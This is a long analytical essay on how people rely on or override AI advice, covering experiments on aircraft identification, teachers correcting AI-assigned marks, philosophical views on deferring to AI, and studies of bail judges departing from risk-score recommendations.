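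The remedy differed between tasks. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent, so simply accepting more advice would have helped them a great deal. In another, people judging whether book reviews were positive or negative were right 88 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Their leaning was already close to neutral, so to do much better they would have had to get better at recognising wrong advice. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in leaning between better and worse performers, although one would expect people who do badly on their own to lean more towards the AI.

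*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested explanations that show people similar examples. These raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that list the features behind the AI's answer, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to accept advice without helping them judge it.

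In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by between 2 and 4 percentage points. This is not clear evidence that they helped people tell good advice from bad, because their effect on how often people followed advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that chance could easily produce.

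### Identifying aircraft

Armed forces have reason to worry about both accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

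Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds with the aircraft partly hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" that had either received extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

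Horowitz and Kahn's main measure was how often people switched. With advice from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret this as aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgement among people who know a lot.

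The switch fraction can't support all of that, because it counts corrected mistakes and new mistakes alike. People who switched 25 per cent of the time may have been correcting more of their errors. An appendix reports a more useful measure, the share of switches that led to the right answer. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This suggests that they became better at telling good advice from bad, whether or not their leaning changed.

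#### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice themselves because all the distinguishing features were at least partly visible.

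| AI advice, easier rounds | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

They conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians but just as prone to algorithm aversion, and that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed incorrect advice. Whether this is correct depends on the denominators used to calculate the percentages.

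The paper describes selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its percentages are out of 1,592 trials for civilians and 516 for cadets, which doesn't fit that description. AI advice appeared in about 45 per cent of rounds, so 702 civilians doing five rounds each would have seen it about 1,580 times, and 236 cadets about 520 times. The totals therefore seem to include every easier round with AI advice, whether right or wrong, and whether or not it contradicted the participant's first answer.

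For wrong advice, this only makes the rates look small. About half of the trials had wrong advice, so the share of wrong advice that people followed should be about twice as high. A statistical model in the paper, restricted to trials with wrong advice, confirms this. It predicts that civilians followed 18.2 per cent of wrong advice (95 per cent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and cadets 8.3 per cent (4.4 to 12.1), so the gap between the groups remains.

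The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. Civilians were counted as rejecting right advice in 718 of the roughly 796 trials where they received it. If all 718 were real rejections, their first answers were wrong about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The count must therefore include many trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If half the trials have right advice and people seldom switch, any group will score a little under 50 per cent on this measure. The close match between 45.1 and 44.4 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the groups were equally reluctant to accept good advice, and the comparison between the two errors is unreliable.

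#### Distrust or confidence

Even a real refusal to switch may reflect confidence in one's first answer rather than distrust of AI, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate the two. Their other results count against a specific distrust of machines. Neither group switched significantly less often for the AI than for the human analyst, so neither showed algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

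Cadets switched much less often than civilians in both sets of figures the paper reports. Its tables give 23 per cent for civilians and 14 per cent for cadets, while its text gives 11.6 and 6.5 per cent. The table figures seem the better choice for the overall rate, because the original survey also reports 23 per cent for its full sample.

They had good reason to, because they were better at the task. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two options. Since the advice was right about half the time, the chance that it was right when it contradicted someone was the same as the chance that the person was wrong, which was 23 per cent for a cadet and 48 per cent for a civilian, going by the practice rounds. A cadet who couldn't tell right advice from wrong would have done best to ignore all of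 it.

However, participants didn't know that the advice was so poor. If a cadet took "extensive testing and training" to mean that the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, she should have thought it 73 per cent likely to be right when it disagreed with her. Refusing to switch would have been a mistake given what she believed, even though it helped her in the experiment.

Cadets did pay attention to those descriptions. By the figures in the text, they switched 8.5 per cent of the time for advisers with extensive testing and 4.6 per cent for those still undergoing it, while civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on well-tested advisers is sensible, but it could not have made the cadets more accurate here, because those advisers were right no more often than the others.

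The difference in skill also affects the comparison on wrong advice. Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, and more of the cadets' first answers probably were. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice changed about 35 per cent of the civilians' right answers and 11 per cent of the cadets'. The cadets look even better on this measure, but perhaps only because they could see what the aircraft was. A civilian who is guessing has little reason to resist advice from anyone. A difference between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of skill's effect.

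#### Three years apart

All the civilians answered in 2022 and all the cadets in May 2025, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of West Point from the effect of those three years. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has not changed much. The first point is sound, but the experiment also measures how people respond to something called an AI algorithm, and by 2025 many students had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes.

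The cadets were also mostly men studying in one country, while the civilians were mostly women and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets finished the survey. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more discerning, but accept that they can't prove this. To test the idea, they could survey new cadets and American civilian students in the same year, survey both groups again after the cadets' training, and count only the rounds in which the advice contradicted a participant's first answer.

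## Telling warranted doubt from prejudice

The West Point cadets rarely changed their answers on an AI's advice, but the experiment could not show whether they distrusted the AI or could identify the aircraft on their own. The same problem arises whenever an overseer treats a machine's judgement differently from a person's, because nobody can call her prejudiced without knowing her reason.

### Five reasons

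Suppose an employment adviser usually accepts a colleague's recommendation about a client but rejects an algorithm's. She might have any of these reasons:

- She believes the algorithm is less accurate than her colleague, and she is right.
- She believes it is less accurate, and she is wrong.
- She knows something about the client that the algorithm's data leave out.
- She would pay more for a mistake if she had accepted it from the algorithm.
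- She dislikes taking advice from a machine, however accurate it is.

If an overseer treats AI and human judgement differently because she believes one is more accurate, whether the difference is warranted depends on whether she is right. She may not be to blame for a false belief if nobody has shown her the accuracy figures, and often there are none. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe "softer" forms of aversion, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about who performs better. An observer who also lacks this evidence can't call the preference a mistake.

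Experts often doubt AI because it lacks information they have. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, a set of four studies on financial technology, found that investment experts trusted AI to use explicit knowledge well but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. This doubt is warranted if the missing information matters to the case and the expert uses it well. An adviser who has interviewed a client therefore has a reason to trust her own judgement over the algorithm's. That reason doesn't extend to a colleague who has only read the client's file, because the colleague lacks the information too.

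Unequal blame can make it rational for an overseer to override good advice. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a worker whose manager is judging his skill. If unskilled workers always followed the algorithm, any override would prove that a worker was skilled, so an unskilled worker could gain a reputation for skill by overriding. In the model, some unskilled workers therefore override the algorithm even though it is more accurate, and they do so more often when it is less certain. This makes sense for the worker's career but is bad for the client. Overriding could be in the client's interest if an algorithm's mistakes hurt clients more than a worker's, for example because they are harder to appeal against.

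A patient may simply prefer a human doctor, but an overseer makes decisions about other people. An overseer's dislike of machines is a poor reason for a job seeker to lose support. Some people believe a human should decide certain matters however accurate the AI is. That is a reason to keep AI out of those decisions, but it does little to justify using the AI and then discounting its correct advice.

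### What economists learned from studying discrimination

Economists face a similar problem when they study why an employer favours applicants from one group, and they traditionally distinguish two sources. In taste-based discrimination, the employer dislikes dealing with members of a group. In statistical discrimination, the employer can't observe how productive an applicant is, so he relies on a correct belief about the group's average. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2020) add a third source, a false belief about the group. They reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination, published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018, and found that fewer than 7 per cent examined whether beliefs were accurate.

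One experiment shows how a mistaken belief can look like prejudice. Participants playing employers saw 20 profiles of people who had answered a set of questions, and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. They offered lower wages to Americans than to Indians because they expected Americans to have done much worse, although the two groups had done equally well. An economist who assumed that the employers knew this would have concluded that they disliked Americans. After seeing the true averages, the employers changed their offers to ten more workers in the direction that corrected the error.

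The adviser's case works the same way. Suppose the algorithm and her colleague are each right 80 per cent of the time, and she accepts advice only when she is confident enough that it is right. Two quite different advisers would then behave identically.

| | Adviser with a false belief | Adviser with a stricter standard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the colleague is right | 80% of the time | 80% of the time |
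| Thinks the algorithm is right | 60% of the time | 80% of the time |
| Confidence she needs to accept the colleague's advice | 75% | 75% |
| Confidence she needs to accept the algorithm's advice | 75% | 90% |
| What she does | Accepts the colleague's, rejects the algorithm's | Accepts the colleague's, rejects the algorithm's |

Comparing outcomes would show that the two sources are equally accurate, which rules out a true belief that the algorithm is worse, but it would not tell the two advisers apart. Asking them how accurate they think the algorithm is, or showing them its record, would. After seeing the record, the adviser with the false belief would start to accept the algorithm's advice, because 80 is above 75, while the other would still refuse it.

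Neither test shows why the second adviser has a stricter standard. A 75 per cent threshold is right for someone who loses three times as much by accepting wrong advice as by rejecting right advice, and a 90 per cent threshold for someone who loses nine times as much. She may dislike machines, or her manager may blame her three times as heavily for an algorithm's mistake as for a colleague's. To find out, a researcher would have to equalise the blame and see whether her behaviour changed.

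#### Asking about beliefs and supplying records

Asking people what they believe can change what they do next. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on detecting lies with an AI adviser, participants estimated how many of the AI's five guesses were right. They were asked after deciding whether to follow the AI, because asking earlier might have affected the decision. But people asked afterwards may adjust their stated belief to fit what they have just done. Researchers could address this by asking one random group before the decision and another after it.

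*Measuring preferences for algorithms* (2024) found that information about an algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it. The experiment also varied how much money people gained or lost by handing over control, which measures any reluctance in money. According to a summary in Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), people still used the algorithm too little after seeing its performance. False beliefs about the algorithm therefore probably don't explain all of the reluctance, and overconfidence might explain some of the rest.

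#### Varying how clearly people can see the answer

Antoniou adapts a model of gender discrimination to algorithms. An evaluator sees an answer, learns whether a human or an algorithm produced it, and judges how good it is. The difference in how she rates identical answers is

aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans).

Here w is the weight she still gives her prior belief after looking at the answer. It equals the precision of her prior belief divided by the sum of that precision and the precision of what she can see for herself.

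Suppose an overseer thinks human answers are 2 points better on average, and takes another 0.3 points off an algorithm's answer because she dislikes algorithms. If she can't judge the answer at all, w, the weight on her prior belief, is 1 and the difference is 2.3 points. The difference falls to 1.3 points if what she sees is as informative as her prior belief, and to 0.5 if it is nine times as informative. If she can see exactly how good the answer is, w is 0 and only the 0.3 points of dislike remain. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a similar result for discrimination between people: discrimination based on beliefs shrinks as evidence of performance becomes more accurate, but discrimination based on taste may not.

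To test the model, Antoniou asked 349 people in the UK to judge whether answers to five economics questions were correct. Antoniou told some participants that the answers came from economists, told others that they came from chatbots, and told a control group nothing about the source. One set of questions had clear mathematical answers, and the other called for judgement. If aversion came from beliefs, it should have appeared on the judgement questions and faded on the mathematical ones.

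The experiment detected no aversion on either the mathematical or the judgement questions. This is weak evidence against aversion, because the experiment had only about a 52 per cent chance of detecting a small-to-moderate difference. The mathematical questions also weren't clear to the participants, who judged 1.18 fewer answers correctly on them than on the judgement questions. The experiment therefore didn't test the model's most useful prediction, which is about people who can plainly see the right answer.

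#### Which test detects which reason

| Reason for treating the AI differently | Is it warranted? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| True belief about accuracy | Yes | Her stated belief matches the outcomes |
| False belief about accuracy | No | Her stated belief doesn't match the outcomes, and her behaviour changes when she sees the track record |
| Information the AI lacks | Yes, if it matters to the case | Her overrides beat the AI's answers, and stop doing so when she doesn't have the information |
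| Unequal costs or blame | Only if the extra cost falls on the people affected | The difference shrinks when the costs are equal |
| Preference about the source | Not when deciding for others | The label still matters when she has checked the answer and the costs are equal |

An overseer may have several of these reasons at once, and they can cancel out. If she thinks algorithms are more accurate but dislikes them, she may treat algorithmic and human judgements alike and look unbiased.

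### Does a label experiment prove prejudice?

Label experiments seem to offer a shortcut, because everyone sees the same judgement. The argument from such an experiment to a charge of prejudice runs as follows:

1. Two groups of overseers see the same judgement about the same case.
2. The groups differ only in whether the label names a person or a machine, and chance decides who sees which label.
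3. One group follows the judgement more than the other, by more than chance would explain.
4. Therefore the label caused the difference.
5. The label has no bearing on whether the judgement is correct.
6. To treat a judgement differently because of something that has no bearing on its correctness is prejudice.
7. Therefore at least some of the overseers are prejudiced.

A well-run experiment establishes everything as far as the fourth step. The main objection is to the fifth, because a label can carry information about reliability. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we have better evidence that a philosophical text's view is worth thinking about if a human expert wrote it than if a language model produced the same text. Similarly, a teacher who knows that her colleagues make a marking error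 in one script out of 5, and the school's software in one out of 20, should react differently to the same surprising mark depending on which of them gave it. The researchers know that the two judgements are identical, but she sees only one of them.

Bohren and colleagues argue that experiments in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names can show that employers discriminate but can't identify the source, because many combinations of belief and taste would produce the same result.

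One reply is that information about reliability is useful only while the answer is in doubt. If a colleague and a calculator both give 17 × 3 as 41, anyone who does the multiplication can tell that both are wrong without knowing their track records. In Antoniou's formula, w is 0 once the answer has been checked. If the label still affects an overseer's judgement after they have verified the answer, beliefs about reliability can't be the cause.

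The reply works only if the overseer actually verifies the advice. If she could check but doesn't bother when the advice comes from a source she trusts, she is basing how carefully she looks on the label. That may be careless, or sensible if checking is slow, but it doesn't show prejudice. Unequal blame can also affect her decision even after she verifies the advice, since she may know that a mark is wrong and still not want to be the person who changed it.

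### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran a label experiment in which the overseers could work out the right answer. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a list stating whether each of its five parts was right or wrong. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10. They told half of the teachers that a colleague had given this mark, and the other half that an AI grading system had.

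The mark of 5 was always wrong. For some teachers, four of the five parts were right, so the work was worth 8 and the mark was harsh. For the rest, only one part was right, so the work was worth 2 and the mark was lenient. Each teacher then gave the mark she thought the work deserved. The researchers measured how far her mark was from the fair one in either direction, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

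| | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (work worth 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient mark (work worth 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers ended up further from the fair mark when they thought a harsh mark came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22 per cent, dividing the adjusted difference of 0.30 by 1.38. The raw difference of 0.20 gives an increase of only 14 per cent. The adjusted figure accounts for teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. Because the labels were assigned at random, these characteristics should have been similar in both groups, and adjusting for them should mainly make the estimate more precise. Instead, the adjustment raised the estimate by half, which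 suggests that the groups happened to differ somewhat. Both figures lie well inside the confidence interval, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The label's effect was small compared with the error that teachers left in place under either label. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the fair mark, 46 per cent would have kept a colleague's harsh mark and 53 per cent an AI's. Teachers could also choose marks in between, so the true shares will differ. They left even more of the error in place when the marks were lenient. *AI blind spot*, an article from Monash Business School at Megalokonomou's university, accurately reports that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates whatever the source, but they didn't correct them well.

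#### Did the direction of the error matter?

The label made no significant difference when the mark was lenient, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. The two adjusted estimates differ by 0.41, with a confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.96 if they are treated as independent. When Goulas and colleagues fitted a single model to both scenarios, the difference was statistically significant. So the evidence that teachers defer to AI specifically when it marks harshly is suggestive, and repeating the experiment would be valuable.

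It would be especially valuable because the researchers may not have planned this comparison from the start. The public part of their registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes two groups of 300 teachers, one for each label, and does not mention harsh and lenient marks. The plan may be in the part that is not public. Averaged over both scenarios, the AI label widened the gap by about 0.1 of a mark, which could easily be chance.

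The AI label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School presents this as one of the study's most striking findings, but the paper cautions that the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap.

#### What the teachers thought of the AI

After giving their marks, teachers used a scale from −5 to 5 to rate whoever had given the first mark on intent, ability, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. They rated the AI lower than the colleague, by around 2 points on most of these qualities when the mark was lenient and by less when it was harsh. In an interview in Dolan's (2026) *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou called the contrast between these ratings and the teachers'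 behaviour the most surprising finding.

Goulas and colleagues tried to explain the effect with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For harsh marks, they attribute 73 per cent of the effect to perceived ability and 47 per cent to perceived responsibility. The shares total more than 100 per cent because the researchers estimated each separately and the ratings overlap.

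The result for ability is hard to reconcile with the ratings. The effect that passes through ability is the product of two numbers: how much the AI label raises the ability rating, and how much a higher rating widens the gap. This product is positive, so both numbers must have the same sign. The paper takes both to be positive, meaning that teachers thought the AI more able and therefore left its mark alone. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the human as more able in both scenarios, which makes the first number negative. The second would then have to be negative too, meaning that teachers who thought more highly of the first marker deferred to it less and departed further from the harsh 5.

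Megalokonomou's own explanation, in the Monash Business School article, is that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The ratings don't clearly support this either. Teachers' opinion of the colleague depended on whether his error was harsh or lenient, but their opinion of the AI did not. So the AI's disadvantage was smaller for harsh marks only because teachers thought less of the harsh colleague than of the lenient one.

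Because the ratings came after the marks, teachers may also have chosen ratings to justify what they had just done. Goulas and colleagues accept that the analysis is only suggestive, and propose experiments that directly vary the marker's track record and accountability.

#### Were the teachers prejudiced?

The list of right and wrong parts was meant to remove any doubt about the answer, so that the label would give teachers no useful information. If the teachers had treated the list as decisive, nearly all of them would have given 8 or 2 under either label, but many evidently did not. Some may have assumed that the parts carried different numbers of marks, or that the first marker had noticed something in the work. Others may have read the list carelessly and stayed near the 5 because it was in front of them. The label could still be relevant to a teacher who remained unsure.

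The experiment therefore shows that an AI label made some teachers correct a harsh mark too little, judged against the fair mark of 8. It doesn't show that a preference for machines caused this, and the teachers' ratings suggest that they had no such preference. A false belief that software doesn't miscount could produce the same result, as could a reluctance to overrule a system that the school might have chosen.

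Some teachers added comments at the end, and about three-quarters of those with reservations about AI marking worried that it can't take account of a pupil's circumstances. One asked how to mark a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. The AI lacks this information, as would a colleague marking an unnamed script, and making the AI more accurate would not answer the objection. Whether a pupil's circumstances should change a mark depends on what marks are for. This concern can't explain the results, because the exercise included no such information.

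The stakes were also low. Each teacher marked one invented exercise in a survey that took a median of about seven minutes. The reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, and no pupil's grade depended on the answer. A teacher with a real class might check more carefully, or she might be tired from marking many scripts and have no list of right and wrong parts. Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could increase or decrease reliance.

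### When deferring to an AI is reasonable

Most overseers can't verify the answer as easily as these teachers could, so they have to decide how much an AI's opinion should count. Philosophers have debated this question about human experts, asking whether an expert's view should replace your own reasons or be added to them.

Linda Zagzebski defends replacement, the view that you should adopt an authority's judgement instead of weighing it with your own reasons. According to *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025), she takes the idea from Joseph Raz's Pre-emption Thesis. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the same view for AI systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users. The argument for it rests on track records. If an authority is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its view, and mixing in your own weaker reasons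 can only lower your accuracy.

That conclusion holds for someone whose reasons are equally weak in every case. Suppose instead that an overseer judges 100 cases and finds 20 of them clear. She gets 19 of the clear cases right and 51 of the other 80, for a total of 70. An AI gets 80 per cent right in both groups.

| What the overseer does | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own view | 70 |
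| Always adopts the AI's view | 80 |
| Keeps her own view in the 20 clear cases and adopts the AI's in the rest | 83 |
| Does the same, but also mistakes 30 doubtful cases for clear ones | 78 |

An overseer does better by using her own reasons if she knows when they are strong, but if she overrates them, she would do better to follow the AI every time. The track-record argument therefore works best as advice to people who can't tell their good judgements from their bad ones, and experiments on overconfidence suggest that many people can't.

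Lange rejects replacement for other reasons, which he thinks apply more strongly to AI than to human experts. An authority may not have considered everything the user knows, but people can assume that an AI has because it is generally successful. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself when a question is beyond her expertise, but an AI often gives no such sign. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained output has no reasons left, so she can't notice when the output stops making sense.

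He prefers what philosophers call a total evidence view, in which the AI's output is one reason to weigh among others. In practice, he proposes that users defer to a proven system unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it.
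- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

The loan officer who knew that an AI had learned from too few people with irregular incomes could appeal to the first or second of these. An employment adviser who learned something important in an interview could appeal to the last. Lange argues that mistrust is reasonable when a system has not been shown to be reliable, and need not be an automatic rejection of new technology.

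His rule is closer to replacement than its name suggests. If none of the four conditions holds, the user defers and gives no weight to her ordinary reasons. The rule also doesn't fit the case of the Greek teachers well. A teacher looking at four right answers out of five had the same script as the first marker, so she had no extra evidence. She should still have overruled the 5, because the evidence she had was decisive. Weighing all the evidence leads directly to that answer, but applying the four conditions doesn't.

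Other philosophers deny that accuracy is enough to make an AI an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, and that high accuracy doesn't oblige people to rely on them. An overseer can accept this and still rely on a system, as people rely on a thermometer without thinking it an expert. By contrast, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) treats a calculator as a legitimate authority for arithmetic, because people understand well enough what it can and can't do. By that standard, an overseer needs to know where a system fails as well as how often it succeeds.

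Lange thinks few current AI systems meet his requirements, which include sustained accuracy in their area, ongoing reliability checks and some way for users to notice when something is wrong. Some medical imaging systems come close. If he is right, an overseer given a new system with no track record should not yet defer to it. She would still have no reason to prefer a colleague's advice unless she had better evidence about the colleague, and few offices keep records of how often their staff are right.

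## Do overrides in real work improve decisions?

If overseers usually override an algorithm because they know something its data leave out, their overrides should lead to better outcomes than the algorithm's decisions would have. Researchers can test this with ordinary records, without asking anyone what they believe. They have tested it most thoroughly for American judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail.

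### The outcomes nobody sees

A bail judge has to predict whether a defendant, if released, will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The records show how released defendants behaved, but not how the jailed ones would have behaved. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this the selective label problem. When a judge overrides the algorithm by jailing someone it would have released, nobody learns whether she was right.

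In an invented example, a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Of those 70, nine commit misconduct, as do three of the ten whom only the judge released. The judge jailed the ten whom only the algorithm would have released.

| | Misconduct among the 70 | Misconduct among the other ten | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 9 | 3 | 15% |
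| Algorithm, if none of its ten would have committed misconduct | 9 | 0 | 11% |
| Algorithm, if five of its ten would have | 9 | 5 | 18% |

The test is meant to detect whether the judge noticed something about the jailed defendants that the risk score missed. Assuming that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score would rule this out in advance.

Judges may also have aims besides preventing misconduct. A sentencing judge may override a low risk score because she thinks the crime deserves prison, so we can't tell from her decision what risk she predicted. Bail decisions suit the test better because the law often limits judges to considering risk.

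### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. (The detailed figures here come from their working paper. Angelova and colleagues reported the same main results in the version published in 2025.)

For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained information the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and any concerns raised by a pretrial officer. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

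The algorithm recommended detention in about 16 per cent of cases, but 54 per cent of those defendants went free. Of the defendants it recommended releasing, 12 per cent stayed in jail. The researchers counted anyone who couldn't pay bail as detained, so a few of these overrides may have been unintended, with the judge setting bail she thought the defendant could afford.

#### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

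A judge may depart from the recommendations only because she is more lenient than the people who designed the algorithm. To set this aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores had gone free instead:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

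Both rates are shares of released defendants. The difference is zero for a lenient judge who ranks defendants just as the algorithm does. A positive difference means her own ranking made her decisions less accurate.

The second rate depends on outcomes that nobody saw, so the researchers had to estimate it. Because the judges worked in rotating shifts, it was largely chance which judge a defendant got. The judges therefore dealt with similar defendants, and the researchers could use one judge's records to estimate what would have happened to people another judge jailed.

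The researchers estimated the misconduct rate if everyone with a risk score below a given cut-off were released. If one judge released all such defendants, her records would show this rate directly. Where no judge released quite all of them, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate for the group against the share of the group she released, drew a line through the points and extended it to 100 per cent. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs to cover every judge's overall release rate.

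The method assumes that the line continues in the same way over its last stretch. That stretch is short for low scores, where many judges released almost everyone, and longer for high scores. Without an assumption like this, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether the best or the worst is assumed about every jailed defendant.

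#### What they found

After allowing for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. On average, judges raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. In a more cautious estimate, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87 per cent still did worse.

They also estimated that 69 per cent of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of defendants at random. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be as low as about 40 per cent.

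The totals show that the judges' choices did little to separate risky defendants from safe ones. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those committed misconduct, or about 13.2 for every 100 defendants who came to court. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 per 100 would have committed misconduct. The 17 in every 100 who were jailed would therefore have added only 1.5 cases, a rate of about 9 per cent, so they seem to have been safer than the people who were released. But the estimate of 14.7 has a margin of about two points either way, so the rate for jailed defendants could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 20 per cent. They could have been more dangerous than the released defendants, but probably only slightly.

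The differences between judges were too consistent to be just luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges who appeared one point worse than the algorithm in the earlier half were about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and at similar risk scores. Experience, gender, race, political party and legal training didn't predict which judges were better. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, and one result that strong could occur by chance.

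Angelova and colleagues tested whether the better judges made better use of the facts the algorithm also had. They trained one model to imitate the better judges' decisions and another to imitate the other judges' decisions, using only those facts. The two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their model, while the others did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from information that the algorithm lacked.

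All the judges had such information, and most used it badly. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were easier on defendants who were charged with violence against an adult or about whom the pretrial officer had noted a specific concern, though both facts did predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case before them. Sometimes a judge handled the new case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

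So an overseer can be right that she knows more than the algorithm and still make worse decisions by acting on that knowledge. The two groups are only loosely defined, though, because the better group includes every judge except those the researchers were at least 90 per cent sure had done worse than the algorithm. Some judges in the better group probably did worse too.

The better judges may also have succeeded partly because of the conditions they set for release. At the same risk score, they were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 percentage points more likely to require supervision. If those conditions helped people stay out of trouble, some of what looks like accurate prediction was the effect of the conditions. A city that wanted to copy the judges' success would then need to fund treatment as well as improve its algorithm.

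### Other aims

By law, judges in this city had to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they may have cared about other things. A judge who worried mainly about violence would look unskilled if the people she released often missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When the researchers separated defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse in every group. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so a trade-off between fairness and accuracy doesn't explain the result.

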